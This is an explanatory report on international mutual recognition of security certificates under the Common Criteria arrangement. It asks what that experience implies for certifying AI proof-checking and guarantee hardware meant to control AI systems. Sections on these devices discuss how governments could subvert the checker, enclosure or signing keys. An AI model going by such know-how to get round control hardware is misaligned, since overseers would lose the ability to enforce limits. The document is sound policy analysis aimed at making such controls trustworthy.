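# Mutual recognition of security certificates between states, and what it implies for AI proof-checking hardware

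## What does a security certificate certify, and what is an AI proof-checking device?

A security certificate is a public statement that a named version of a product passed a defined security evaluation. Many states run certification programmes because governments depend on security hardware that they cannot easily examine, such as the chips in passports and bank cards and the modules that store encryption keys. An evaluation laboratory, usually a commercial firm, examines and tests the product. A certification body, usually a government office, oversees the laboratories, reviews their reports and issues the certificates.

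Makers sell the same chip in many countries, and evaluating it separately in each would be slow and expensive. Some states have therefore agreed to mutual recognition, which means they give each other's certificates equal weight without repeating the evaluation. The widest such agreement is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), named after the Common Criteria, an international standard for describing and evaluating the security of IT products.

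Since 2023, several AI researchers have proposed a security device that lets an AI system run or act only after checking a mathematical proof that the system keeps to a stated rule. If states come to rely on such devices in one another's data centres, somebody will have to certify them. Existing mutual recognition arrangements are the best record of how states have handled that problem for other hardware.

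### One chip, from claim to certificate

In July 2025 the German company Infineon obtained a certificate for a security controller, a small processor for smart cards that stores keys and performs encryption. Readers can follow the chip through each stage in the public report from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2025).

Infineon began with a security target, the document in which a maker defines the product, lists the threats against it and describes the functions that counter them. The threats include leakage of keys during encryption, physical probing of the circuit, forced malfunctions and manipulation of memory. Infineon took this list from a protection profile, a reusable statement of security requirements for one class of product (in this case a 2014 profile for security chips). A maker can write a target without a profile, but profiles make rival chips comparable.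 Both documents draw on the Common Criteria. *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a set of slides from the security-testing company atsec, explains that the standard offers catalogues of requirements to choose from, and that a separate methodology sets the minimum that evaluators must do. The criteria are also published as an ISO standard. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) is the fifth edition of its first part, but BSI worked from the 2022 version of the criteria.

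The laboratory was TÜV Informationstechnik, a commercial firm that BSI recognises for this work. Laboratories in such programmes normally need accreditation, which is a formal finding by an outside body that they are competent to carry out a given kind of test. TÜV's evaluators repeated Infineon's own functional tests, compared the results, and ran further tests on simulations, emulations and real chips. They then attacked the chip, using both Infineon's test set-up and their own. No attack at the level the criteria call "high" attack potential succeeded, but this result assumes that users apply every protective measure Infineon prescribes. Outsiders cannot fully reconstruct the examination because the current catalogue of smart-card attack methods that guided it is confidential.

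BSI monitored the evaluation to keep procedures and ratings consistent across laboratories. TÜV finished the evaluation on 1 July 2025. BSI then compared the result with its other cases, wrote the public report and signed the certificate on 10 July. The evaluation took less work than a first one would have because BSI had certified an earlier version in 2024. TÜV reused some of those results and concentrated on changes in the methodology and guidance documents and on new penetration tests.

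The certificate gives the result as "EAL 6 augmented by ALC_FLR.1". EAL stands for Evaluation Assurance Level, a scale from 1 to 7 for how deeply evaluators examined a product. At EAL 1 they test its functions against its documentation, and at EAL 7 the maker has to supply a formally verified design. The suffix means that the maker must also have procedures for handling flaws found later. A separate scale, the vulnerability analysis level or AVA_VAN, runs from 1 to 5 and grades how capable an attacker the evaluators considered, based on factors such as the time, expertise and equipment an attack needs. EAL 6 includes the top grade, AVA_VAN.5, but a product can reach that grade with a lower EAL. BSI's *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2025-12-0001* (2025), for example, covers a different Infineon controller that holds EAL 5 with AVA_VAN.5. For hardware that a hostile government might attack,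 the AVA_VAN grade is arguably more informative than the EAL.

### What the certificate does not promise

The July certificate covers fourteen chip identifiers in one design step, three firmware versions, and specific versions of optional software libraries. BSI does not extend the result to later versions or to chips from other production sites without further investigation.

The conditions of use matter just as much. Infineon's security target places one duty on the developer of the card's software and seven on the company that builds the card. Customers install software through a loader on the chip, which they can order with a weaker form of authentication that does not protect against impostors. The certificate still covers chips with that option, because one of the eight duties makes the customer responsible for keeping impostors out. A buyer who looks only at the "EAL 6" rating would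 miss this condition.

BSI did not rate the strength of the encryption algorithms as part of the evaluation. It marked several of the chip's functions as falling below 120 bits of security, the level under which it no longer considers a function secure without examining the application. BSI also states explicitly that the certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

The certificate also becomes less reliable over time because attack methods improve. BSI therefore limited it to five years, until 9 July 2030, and reserved the right to revoke it if an exploitable weakness is found. Where others build on the result, BSI recommends a fresh assessment at regular intervals, for example every year. BSI's December 2025 report on the other controller states that the certificate confirms the product's assurance on the day of issue.

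### Four ways to treat a foreign certificate

Suppose a ministry in another country wants to buy the Infineon chip. That country's government can treat the German certificate in four ways, which differ in how much work they save and whom the government has to trust.

| Treatment | Work the state still does | What it saves | Whom it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the evaluation | Full examination, review and its own certificate | Nothing | Its own laboratory and certification body |
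| Accept the laboratory's test results | Review of the evidence and its own certificate | The testing | The foreign laboratory and the body that accredited it |
| Accept the certificate (mutual recognition) | A check that the certificate falls within the agreement | The testing and the review | The foreign certification body, and through it the laboratory |
| Share one programme (joint programme) | A part in writing and supervising the common rules | The testing, the review and a separate national rulebook | Every body that issues certificates under the programme |

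Repeating the evaluation requires the least trust from the state but the most from the maker, who has to show its design documents to a laboratory that answers to a foreign government. Each new evaluation adds another place from which those documents could leak.

Chip evaluators already do something close to accepting test results when one product contains another. For example, Infineon's controller comes with a technical report so that, when a company wants a certificate for a card built on the chip, the card's evaluators can build on the earlier findings. A state that wanted to work this way with foreign laboratories would need similarly detailed evidence, because the public summary would not contain enough detail for a review.

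Under mutual recognition, the accepting state no longer looks at the evidence. The members of the CCRA say on the Common Criteria website that they want certified products to be usable "without the need for further evaluation". To support this, they set requirements for certification bodies, including periodic assessments and, for new bodies, shadow certification, in which experts from existing members follow the body's work on real products. Members therefore judge each institution once and renew that judgement from time to time, whereas the other treatments would require a judgement about every chip.

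A joint programme also removes the separate national rulebooks. For example, BSI issued the December 2025 certificate under a 2024 European Union regulation that set up one scheme for all member states. But BSI is a national office, and EU rules reserve certification at the scheme's "high" assurance level to national authorities. A French or Polish buyer of that controller therefore depends on BSI's competence much as it would under mutual recognition.

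States also apply more than one of these treatments to the same product. Signatories to SOG-IS, a European agreement, recognise the July certificate in full, at EAL 6. Under the CCRA, recognition of the same certificate stops at EAL 2 plus the flaw-handling requirement. A CCRA member outside SOG-IS is therefore committed to recognising only part of TÜV's work, and if it wants to rely on the rest, it has to decide for itself how far to trust it.

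### A device that checks proofs

A proof-checking device is tamper-resistant hardware that allows code to run or an action to proceed only after it has checked a formal proof that a stated rule holds. A formal proof is a sequence of steps in a precise logical language, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it mechanically.

The idea builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that it satisfies a given specification, so the recipient can check the proof instead of trusting the supplier. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, extended this to AI systems more capable than their makers, and to physical machines. In outline, people write a rule as a formal specification, with AI assistance, and an AI system writes a program and a proof that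 the program obeys the rule. A checker inside secure hardware, which the AI may not write, goes through the proof, and the hardware runs the program only if every step is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro describe graphics processors (the chips that run most AI) that accept only such code, drones that cannot take off without a proof of safety, and DNA synthesisers with the same kind of restriction.

The scheme relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. The search is hard because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, while checking a proof takes time proportional to its length. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, that consists of 300 lines of Python. People can read a program this short closely, without having to understand the AI system or even the proof. It also does not matter whether the system that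 wrote the proof is honest, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which supplies a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. Even with a flawless proof, the system may be unsafe if the model is wrong. By the paper's bound, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over *n* steps will in fact be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in ten thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 90 per cent.

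The two papers also differ over what the proof should cover. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most powerful systems under their scheme will not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Instead, they expect AI to translate what networks have learned into ordinary code. Dalrymple and colleagues do not specify how the AI system works internally and would also accept a guarantee about its outputs. A proof-checking device can therefore check a program once, before it runs, or check each proposed action before it takes effect.

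Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable advanced AI. They reason from a theorem of Kurt Gödel that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may well find it. This argument holds within a formal model, but a chip is also a physical object, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that formally verified systems have been broken through attacks on the hardware they run on. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that the security of their whole scheme depends on the hardware that checks the proofs. They want proofs about that hardware too, including proofs that it would detect every physically possible attack, but they list this among their open problems.

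*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British research agency ARIA with Dalrymple among its authors, gives the most detailed later design, which is more modest than Dalrymple's original. It proposes placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and the outside world and monitors what goes in and out. The processor can either sign statements about the work (for example, that a training run stayed below a limit on computation) or block work that breaks a rule. If somebody tampers with the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys. Dalrymple's original version would have enforced a multilateral set of rules on the chip alone, without reporting anything to any authority.

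Petrie and colleagues judge key parts of that version infeasible, at least for the first generations. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, and many safety properties still lack definitions precise enough for an automatic check. That version would also require confidence that the checks, the update mechanism and the enclosure were all essentially flawless, which an untried technology cannot justify. They therefore expect early devices to need occasional physical inspections and a register of owners and locations. A guarantee processor of this kind need not check formal proofs, but it is similar enough to a proof-checking device that most of what follows about certifying one applies to the other. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the engineering part of the study, raises the possibility of a certification process like that for FIPS 140-3, the US standard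 for cryptographic modules.

Suppose two rival states agree not to run certain AI systems without a proof of compliance, and each installs proof-checking devices in its own data centres. Either state can recheck the proofs at home, because a valid proof is valid everywhere. But neither can see whether the device in the other country contains the published checker, whether its enclosure would withstand the other government's engineers, or whether anyone has a copy of the signing key from the factory. The smart-card threats in Infineon's security target come from people who get hold of a card, whereas the most likely attacker here is a government that owns the building and has a national budget.

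Petrie and colleagues offer their hardware as a substitute for a trusted third party, since they think it extremely difficult to find an inspector whom all major powers would accept. But someone has to vouch for the hardware too. They propose open designs, joint review, factory monitoring and destructive examination of sample devices. They concede that a first generation would not be entirely trustworthy, because its chips would come from production lines that no international body had examined. A state that cannot take part in these checks has to rely on whoever did them and signed the certificate. If the signer is the government that houses the device, the relying state still has to take its rival's word.

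## How does the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement work?

Agencies from thirteen countries signed an early version of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), the *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000). Twenty-six countries ratified the current version on 8 September 2014, according to the Spanish government's *Settlement on the recognition of certificates of Common Criteria*. The 2014 version narrowed the range of certificates that members agree to accept, but its articles on membership, admission and disputes largely follow the earlier text.

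### Who can join and what members promise

Only government organisations can sign the arrangement, but they need not be security agencies. In 2000 the signatories included Canada's signals-intelligence service, Finland's Ministry of Finance and, for the United States, both the national standards institute and the National Security Agency. The membership is still mixed, and Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists an office of the Department of Defense for the United States, the national standards institution for Turkey and the Federal Chancellery for Austria.

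Members are either authorising or consuming participants. An authorising participant backs a certification body in its own country, and all other members accept that body's certificates. A consuming participant accepts these certificates, but the other members have not agreed to accept any that it issues. Consuming participants need no laboratories or certification staff, so a small country can join as one at little cost.

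The arrangement had 36 participants after Cyprus joined as a consuming participant in the summer of 2025. Cyprus's Digital Security Authority dates its entry to July. Common Criteria announced it on 5 August and had announced no later arrival as of 31 May 2026. Eighteen of the 36 are authorising participants, a total reached in March 2023 when the arrangement accepted Qatar's certification body. Nine countries have joined since mid-2017, all as consumers, and only Poland has since become an authorising participant. Belgium and Cyprus joined after the European Union had adopted its own certification scheme, so the two systems exist side by side.

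The glossary of the 2014 text defines recognising a certificate as acknowledging that the other country's laboratory and certification body appear to have worked professionally and met the arrangement's conditions. The recognising member also declares its intention to give the resulting certificates equal weight. It makes no claim of its own about whether the product is secure.

Under Article 5, the laboratory must have used the agreed criteria and evaluation methods. The certification body that oversaw it must be one that the members have accepted as compliant, and its certificates and public reports must satisfy the arrangement's objectives. A laboratory normally needs both accreditation and a licence from the certification body, although a government can also set up a laboratory by law if it meets the same requirements. All certificates that meet these conditions are equivalent, so in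 principle a member cannot treat a certificate from Malaysia as weaker than one from Germany.

Every member has a seat on the Management Committee, which runs the arrangement. A smaller Executive Subcommittee prepares the committee's decisions, and a Development Board maintains the criteria. The arrangement has no laboratories or certifiers of its own, so national programmes do all the technical work.

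### One government body per country

Each authorising country may have only one certification body, and it cannot be purely commercial. The signatories of the 2000 text were more open to private bodies. They accepted that such bodies could do trustworthy work, so they separated issuing a certificate, which a private body might do, from authorising and recognising it, which only governments could do. The term "authorising participant" comes from this separation.

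Two consuming members that wanted to become authorising members asked about having several certification bodies or a commercial one. The Management Committee ruled out both in the CCRA's *Multiple CBs within one country / Commercial CBs* (2006). It conceded that some clauses of the arrangement would permit them, but argued that the arrangement depends on government organisations trusting each other's technical judgement, and that meeting a set of standards is not enough to create that trust. Among other concerns, it doubted whether commercial bodies could resist pressure from people with a financial interest in a certificate, keep information confidential and afford as much oversight as a government office.

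The argument about judgement has some force. In the preamble to the 2000 text, the members acknowledged that even the most careful criteria cannot cover every situation, so evaluators and the officials who oversee them often have to rely on expert opinion. An accreditor can check whether an office has a procedure for hard cases, but it is much more difficult to check whether the office resolves them well. Officials who regularly meet to discuss such cases are probably better placed to judge that.

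The rule also prevents certification bodies within one country from competing for customers by being lenient, although the committee did not give this as a reason. Bodies in different countries can still compete this way, because a maker can take its product to a body in another member country. Countries have a reason to want that business, so the arrangement needs some way to check that every body applies the same standard.

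### How a certification body earns acceptance

A country must spend at least two years as a consuming participant before it can become an authorising participant. The Management Committee set this minimum in the CCRA's *Time criteria required to transfer from a Certificate Consuming Participant* (2006), reasoning that a newcomer needs time to build a working national programme and learn how the arrangement operates. Poland took just over four years, joining in December 2018 and becoming an authorising participant in February 2023.

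The applicant then goes through a shadow certification under the rules in the CCRA's *Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020). It applies in writing and agrees to pay all the visiting team's costs, whether or not it succeeds. It must also declare that no law or official order gives it, or the products it certifies, an unfair advantage under the arrangement. The Executive Subcommittee chooses a team of at least two experts, each with at least two years' experience as a certifier in a national programme, and the Management Committee approves the team. Other members can send observers.

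The team starts reading the applicant's documents about four weeks before the visit. It looks at how the certification body trains its staff, handles conflicts of interest, licenses laboratories and keeps decisions consistent across cases. The applicant also offers at least two finished or mostly finished product evaluations, and the team chooses one to study closely.

The visit lasts up to two weeks. The experts review the records of the chosen evaluation: the security target, the laboratory's technical reports, the certifier's comments on them and the minutes of meetings. They interview the certifiers and ask how they settled contentious points. If one evaluation does not show enough of the body's work, they ask for material from the other.

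The experts ask whether the laboratory gave the certification body good enough evidence to judge the evaluation, and whether the body used that evidence properly. They do not repeat the laboratory's tests, and the CCRA procedure tells them not to review its work independently. For the laboratory's competence, they only need the certification body to describe how it establishes that competence.

The team's verdict is "compliant", "conditionally compliant" or "non-compliant". If the experts disagree, their report includes majority and minority opinions. An applicant with faults to correct has 30 days to propose remedies and six months to carry them out. The Management Committee then holds a 75-day ballot, and the applicant needs unanimous consent. Since every member sits on the committee, a consuming participant that has never certified anything can block a new authorising participant.

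A shadow certification is good evidence of the applicant's ordinary competence, but much weaker evidence of its honesty. The visitors do the same job at home and see the complete file, and months of consistent records would be difficult to fake. However, the applicant knows when the visitors are coming, selects the cases they can choose from, and can remove sensitive information from documents before sharing them. A government that ran a careful programme but planned to certify one deliberately weakened product later could easily pass. This is unlikely to be a problem for most commercial products, but the most likely attacker on a proof-checking device is a government.

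### How members renew their trust

A certification body's staff and methods change, so one successful assessment is not enough. Under article 6, members should reassess each accepted body at least every five years. The reviewers are again peers from other national programmes, who check that the body still shares the arrangement's objectives and applies the criteria properly.

Under Annex D, these assessments need the consent of the state whose body is under review, and that state can withdraw its consent after the work has begun. A member that expects an embarrassing result can therefore stop the review. The main deterrent is presumably that this would alarm the other members, but they have no right to continue the inspection. They would have to decide whether to keep accepting that country's certificates based on the evidence they already had.

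An applicant faces closer scrutiny than an established member because it must satisfy all the members to gain its status, whereas an established member keeps its status unless the others act.

### A printer certified in Japan and bought in Canada

Japan and Canada are both authorising participants. Suppose a Japanese company makes an office printer that stores scanned documents on an internal disk, and a Canadian ministry wants to buy it.

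The company first looks for a suitable protection profile. Printers and copiers have a collaborative protection profile (cPP), meaning one written by an international technical community and endorsed by the members. The community published version 1.1 in December 2025. The company writes a security target that follows this profile and hires a laboratory licensed by the Japanese certification body. After the evaluation and review, the Japanese body signs the certificate and adds the arrangement's mark.

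The Japanese body also publishes a certification report and the security target, from which the company may have removed confidential details. The certificate and report can be in Japanese, although the CCRA recommends English for entries on the common website. The printer now appears on that website's list of certified products.

The Canadian official preparing the purchase can start from that list. She checks that the certificate is current, that it covers the model and firmware version on offer, and that it claims the right profile. She also needs to read the conditions of use. Canada's certification body does not test the printer again. The official cannot get the laboratory's full findings just by asking, because under article 8 of the 2000 text a member can pass on a company's commercial secrets only with the company's written agreement.

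The ministry can still buy a different printer, but it should not require a second evaluation before buying this one. If the ministry wanted the printer for classified documents, article 3 would allow Canada to decline to recognize the certificate for that use.

If the company had ignored the profile and asked for an evaluation at EAL 4, Canada would have to recognize the certificate only up to EAL 2, as it does for Infineon's chip. The same limit applies to every certificate at EAL 3 or above that follows no collaborative profile, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*. To make this limit clear to buyers, Germany's certification body, BSI, puts a note on each certificate about whether and how far the arrangement covers it, according to its *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*.

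The printer stays on the main list for five years, a limit the Development Board approved in 2017. Since 1 June 2019, older certificates have moved to an archive unless the certification body extends their validity. Archiving does not make the printer less secure, and the ministry may well keep using it at its own risk. If the Japanese body withdraws the certificate earlier, it has to announce this in its product list.

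### What happens when members disagree

Suppose Canadian specialists take the printer apart and find that deleted documents are still readable on the disk, although the certificate covers secure deletion. They suspect the Japanese laboratory did not test this function properly. Article 11 describes what Canada can do.

Canada first has to negotiate with Japan, and both sides should make every effort to settle the matter. Japan might reopen the case, correct the certificate or show that the Canadians had configured the printer wrongly. If the talks fail, the dispute goes to the Management Committee, which discusses it and documents its findings. Under article 11 the committee cannot impose a solution. If the disagreement persists, Canada may stop recognising the affected certificates, but it has to notify the committee if it does.

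Each member makes this last decision for itself, so Australia could still recognise a certificate that Canada had refused. A refusal covers only the affected certificates. If Canada traced the fault to the laboratory's general method, it could presumably treat every certificate that depended on that method as affected, but it would not have to reject the whole Japanese programme.

The Japanese company has no part in this procedure and no legal remedy under the arrangement, even though it paid for the evaluation and may lose the sale. In article 18 the members declare that the arrangement creates no rights or obligations that outsiders could invoke, that it does not bind them in national, international or European law, and that they will not try to enforce it in any court. Under the same article, neither a certificate nor its recognition is a warranty, so Canada could not claim damages from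 Japan under the arrangement if documents leaked from the printer.

### Why states accept a promise that binds nobody

The signatories avoided the language of obligation throughout the arrangement. In 2000 they wrote that they "plan to cooperate" and that each member "should recognise" the others' certificates. Any member can leave, or give up its authorising role, by giving written notice.

One likely reason the arrangement is not legally binding is that its signatories are agencies. A standards institute or an intelligence service can usually make an arrangement with its foreign counterparts without asking parliament to ratify a treaty. A binding promise would also be unattractive because it would allow a foreign government, or perhaps a court, to insist that a state use equipment its own experts distrust. Few governments would sign that, and those that did would probably demand so many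 exceptions that it would commit them to little.

The non-binding version still spares members duplicated work. FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency that houses the country's certification body, expects such duplication when customers have to examine products themselves. Consuming participants get the results of other countries' work at little cost. Authorising participants pay for a national programme, but companies that use it gain access to government buyers in 35 other countries with one evaluation.

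Certification bodies have reason to be careful mainly because companies want certificates that other members accept. If the Japanese body became careless and other members stopped accepting its certificates, companies would take their products to another country's programme. Each member can decide alone to refuse a certificate, without going to court. Officials also have a reputation to protect among colleagues who may one day review their work.

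The UK and New Zealand both gave up the authorising role because they judged that it no longer justified the effort. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre did so in 2019, explaining that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole, that British demand for certificates was limited, and that running a certification programme was no longer a good use of its resources. New Zealand, which had shared a certification body with Australia, followed in October 2021. Both countries remained as consuming participants and continue to accept certificates issued by others. When Poland and Qatar became authorising participants in 2023, the total returned to eighteen, the same as in January 2019.

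So members can reduce their part in the arrangement without a dispute, and this flexibility has probably helped it last. The discipline is seriously limited, however, because a member can refuse a bad certificate only if it discovers the fault, and normally nobody outside the issuing country sees the detailed evidence. Members also take only a modest risk in trusting each other, since their commitment covers collaborative profiles and the lower evaluation levels, and article 3 excludes classified uses. A mistake about an office printer can be serious, but a state can usually discover it, stop buying the product and recover. It could not recover so easily if it had limited its own AI systems in return for a rival's promise and the rival's proof-checking devices turned out to let forbidden systems run.

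## Why did the Common Criteria states cut back what they recognise?

In September 2014 the members of the CCRA agreed to recognise each other's certificates only up to EAL 2, unless the product follows a collaborative protection profile. The limit had been EAL 4 since 2000. The members wanted evaluation results that were cheaper and that buyers could compare. At least some of them also seem to have doubted that an EAL 4 certificate meant the same thing in every country that issued one.

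### The two scopes

The 2000 text of the CCRA covered claims against any of the requirements that make up EAL 1 to EAL 4, whether the maker had followed a protection profile or written its own security target from scratch. Members could have added higher levels by unanimous agreement, but in 2014 they narrowed recognition instead.

The current Article 2, which Common Criteria summarised in May 2014 before the members signed it, gives products two routes to recognition. A product can claim requirements from EAL 1 and 2, plus those on flaw handling, with or without a protection profile. Or it can follow a collaborative protection profile, and members will recognise whatever requirements that profile contains, up to EAL 4.

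| Certificate | Recognition under the 2000 text | Recognition under the 2014 text |
|---|---|---|
| EAL 2, with or without a profile | Full | Full |
| EAL 4, without a collaborative profile | Full | As EAL 2 |
| EAL 6, such as Infineon's chip | As EAL 4 | As EAL 2 |
| Collaborative profile | No such profiles existed | Full, for requirements up to EAL 4 |

At EAL 4 the maker has to give evaluators its source code or chip design data, whereas at EAL 2 they work from the product itself and descriptions of its design. A member that treats a foreign EAL 4 certificate as EAL 2 therefore disregards the evaluators' review of the code or chip design data.

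The members phased the change in. BSI explains that certificates issued before 8 September 2014 keep their old recognition, and that makers updating one of these certificates could use the old rules until 8 September 2017.

### The American case against assurance levels

The United States had already changed its own programme. In September 2007 its certification body, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency manages, still favoured deeper evaluations. It announced that it would accept products for national-security customers if they followed a US government profile or aimed for EAL 4 or above. About five years later it stopped using EALs altogether.

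NIAP's director, Janine Pedersen, gave the reasons in Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology*. She said that a generic scale did not suit any particular technology, and that evaluation had become "a paperwork exercise" with too little testing of the product. Officials also found the results too subjective, because two laboratories could reach very different findings on the same product, depending on what each decided to measure. Companies routinely waited years for a certificate, and a 2004 industry report estimated that each one cost hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars.

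NIAP replaced the levels with protection profiles that prescribe the tests as well as the security functions. A firewall profile, for example, can specify what traffic the evaluator sends and what the product must block. Every laboratory then does the same work. atsec (2013) thought this sensible because it considered the general method for estimating an attacker's capability too vague to be useful where a profile's writers could design tests for the specific technology. The new approach could also be fast. NIAP finished evaluating two generations of Samsung's Galaxy phone before their release, although Federal News Network counted this as the reformed programme's only major success at that point.

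Much of the technology industry wanted a similar reform. *Common Criteria Embrace, Reform, Extend* (2011), an industry discussion draft, said that results varied between laboratories and that even small product changes could require an expensive new certificate. It also said that customers had been confused and recognition eroded because a maker that writes its own security target can limit the evaluation to the parts it wants examined. It proposed a set of profiles with fewer "levels" and more measurable criteria.

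In an earlier industry report, the National Cyber Security Partnership recommended that the US government stop requiring evaluations above basic EAL 4 for commercial products. It reasoned that officials mainly wanted these evaluations because they included a search for vulnerabilities, which the criteria could require at lower levels instead.

Companies also worried about what would happen if the arrangement failed. Intel (2011) warned that countries were setting up their own certification processes, which would burden makers and could raise costs. For a company that sells worldwide, shallow certification that 26 countries recognise is probably better than deep certification that it has to repeat in each.

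### What the members agreed in Paris

The Management Committee met in Paris on 17 September 2012 and agreed on a plan for the arrangement. The plan's first aim, according to the CCRA's *Vision Statement*, was to make ordinary commercial products more secure "without severely impacting price and timely availability". Technical communities of governments, makers and laboratories would write collaborative profiles to achieve this. The CCRA (2012) wanted a profile for every class of product in which several makers were each supplying their own security target.

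Collaborative profiles would normally stop at EAL 2. A community could include requirements up to EAL 4 only if it showed that certification programmes in different countries could reproduce the evaluation work. A certificate that claimed a collaborative profile could not include deeper examination or extra security functions. The profile therefore sets a maximum as well as a minimum, which makes products easier to compare, but a maker cannot use the same certificate to show that its product is better.

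The committee did not want to abolish deeper evaluation. It left this to national requirements, bilateral agreements and groups such as SOG-IS.

Every member supported collaborative profiles, but two unnamed nations objected to the EAL 2 limit (CCRA, 2012). The members agreed on a new text in principle a year later, and all 26 had ratified it by September 2014. The objectors may have found it easier to sign because they could still recognise higher levels under other agreements.

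### The case for expert judgement

Some of the strongest criticism of the Paris plan came from atsec, whose laboratories carried out these evaluations. Gerald Krummeck, the head of its German laboratory, argued in atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) that products differ too much, even within one category, for a checklist to cover what matters. He compared evaluators to doctors, who may use a checklist to avoid missing a step but must also be able to diagnose diseases that aren't on it. He also compared them to judges, who may reach different verdicts as long as each gives reasons that a higher court can review.

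Krummeck also suspected that some members no longer trusted other countries' certificates at the levels they had previously accepted. He thought they should have responded by improving the weaker laboratories.

His colleague Helmut Kurth gave an example of the problem in atsec's *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013). Kurth had spent 18 months helping to write a profile for operating systems. The participants agreed fairly easily on what an operating system should do, but hardly at all on how to examine one. When somebody asked whether evaluators of an open-source product could read its source code, one certification body at first said no, because this would make evaluations less comparable. The rule would have made results more uniform by keeping evaluators from reading code that any attacker could read.

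Kurth objected that the arrangement did not specify what technical skills laboratories and certification bodies needed, and had no detailed procedures for checking that they produced comparable results. He did not oppose collaborative profiles, but he expected them to fail without such requirements and procedures.

Readers who replied to Krummeck narrowed the disagreement. One pointed out that a laboratory can make its work repeatable without a checklist, by documenting its tests well enough for another laboratory to follow. Krummeck agreed. Another defended NIAP, arguing that slow evaluations ended with certificates for products no longer on sale, and added that NIAP was keeping the search for vulnerabilities, where some subjectivity was acceptable.

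Both sides are probably right about the products they had in mind. The functions of a network switch are well understood, and a fixed set of tests should find most of the faults that matter to an ordinary buyer. A secure chip faces attackers who look for methods that nobody has listed, so its evaluators need the freedom to invent attacks. But neither Pedersen nor Krummeck offered evidence of how much laboratories differed. An obvious experiment would give several laboratories the same product without telling them what the others found.

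### How many collaborative profiles followed

In August 2013, Kurth found 119 protection profiles listed on the official website, none of them collaborative. According to Common Criteria, the first four collaborative profiles came out in February 2015 and covered network devices, firewalls and two parts of full-disk encryption. Profiles for databases and for dedicated security components (the parts of a device that protect its keys) followed in 2020, and one for printers and copiers in 2022. There were seven by the end of 2025, plus add-on modules for biometrics and for managing disk encryption across an organisation.

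The 2011 industry draft had called for mutually recognised profiles within six to eight months, which proved very optimistic. Governments set out the basic requirements for USB storage devices in January 2014, and the technical community published a draft profile in August 2015. A similar project for application software began in 2016 and reached a public draft in 2021. By the end of 2025, Common Criteria had not announced a final version of either profile.

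Makers nevertheless kept applying for certificates. CCLab's *2021 Common Criteria Statistics Report*, using figures from the Spanish company jtsec, gives 411 new certificates for 2021, the highest number up to then and slightly above the 395 issued in 2016. EAL 2 was the most common single level, with 71 certificates.

Of about 370 certificates in 2022, CCLab counted 139 (38 per cent) that followed a profile and had no EAL. Only some of these profiles were collaborative, because NIAP's national profiles have no EAL either. The most popular profile, for network devices, was used for 46 products. If this was the collaborative version, as seems likely, the reform's most widely used profile covered about one certificate in eight.

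High-assurance evaluations also increased, from 41 per cent of certificates in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2022. CCLab puts EAL 1 to 3 in its low-assurance group, so "high-assurance" presumably means EAL 4 and above. These certificates therefore involved deeper evaluation than the CCRA recognises. Makers evidently paid for it for other reasons, such as recognition within Europe or the demands of particular customers.

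Both approaches were still in use in 2026. On 1 June the French certification body certified a smart-card application for five years at EAL 4 with additions. On the same day NIAP certified a Juniper network switch for two years. sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a research database, lists the switch as EAL 1. The database held 6,788 certificates on 24 August 2026. Chips and smart cards are the largest category, with 33 per cent, while network devices have 14 per cent. Most of the certificates are no longer current, judging by Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products List*, which in 2025 contained 1,786 active certificates and 4,417 archived ones.

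These numbers show that the narrower scope did not drive makers away, but they do not measure whether certified products became more secure, which was the committee's main aim. Measuring that would require comparing the flaws found in products certified before and after the change.

### Members that stopped issuing certificates

The UK stopped issuing certificates in 2019 and New Zealand in 2021 because they no longer thought it worth the effort. British officials stressed that security also depends on good product development, sound system design, network monitoring and a quick response to threats. They promised to keep helping write collaborative profiles, so British experts can still influence the tests foreign laboratories carry out.

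Singapore had left the arrangement in June 2015 because it could not staff its programme at a level it considered satisfactory. It returned as a consuming participant a year later and became an authorising one in January 2019.

None of the three blamed the reduced scope, but the British statement is still discouraging for the reformers. They had expected cheaper and more relevant evaluations to attract manufacturers, yet four years after the first collaborative profiles, Britain, a founding member, found little demand for a certification body of its own. A government can also do without its own body more easily when every member has to accept the certificates that others issue.

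### A common level for members of unequal skill

In 2011 fifteen of the 26 members could issue certificates, and India became the seventeenth issuer in August 2013. The arrangement treats all their certificates as equivalent, so a member that doubts one of the seventeen certification bodies cannot simply give that body's certificates less weight. It can dispute particular certificates, but that means accusing a partner government's office of poor work. Lowering the recognised level for everyone avoids that accusation, which may be part of why the members chose it.

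Kurth's alternative was to define the necessary skills and check them more strictly. This would have preserved the value of an EAL 4 certificate, but some members might have failed the check. Any change to the 2000 text needed unanimous agreement, so a member that expected to fail could have blocked the change. A large group that decides by consensus will therefore tend to settle on a level that its weaker members can reliably meet. Smaller groups whose members have similar skills can recognise higher levels, as SOG-IS has done for chips.

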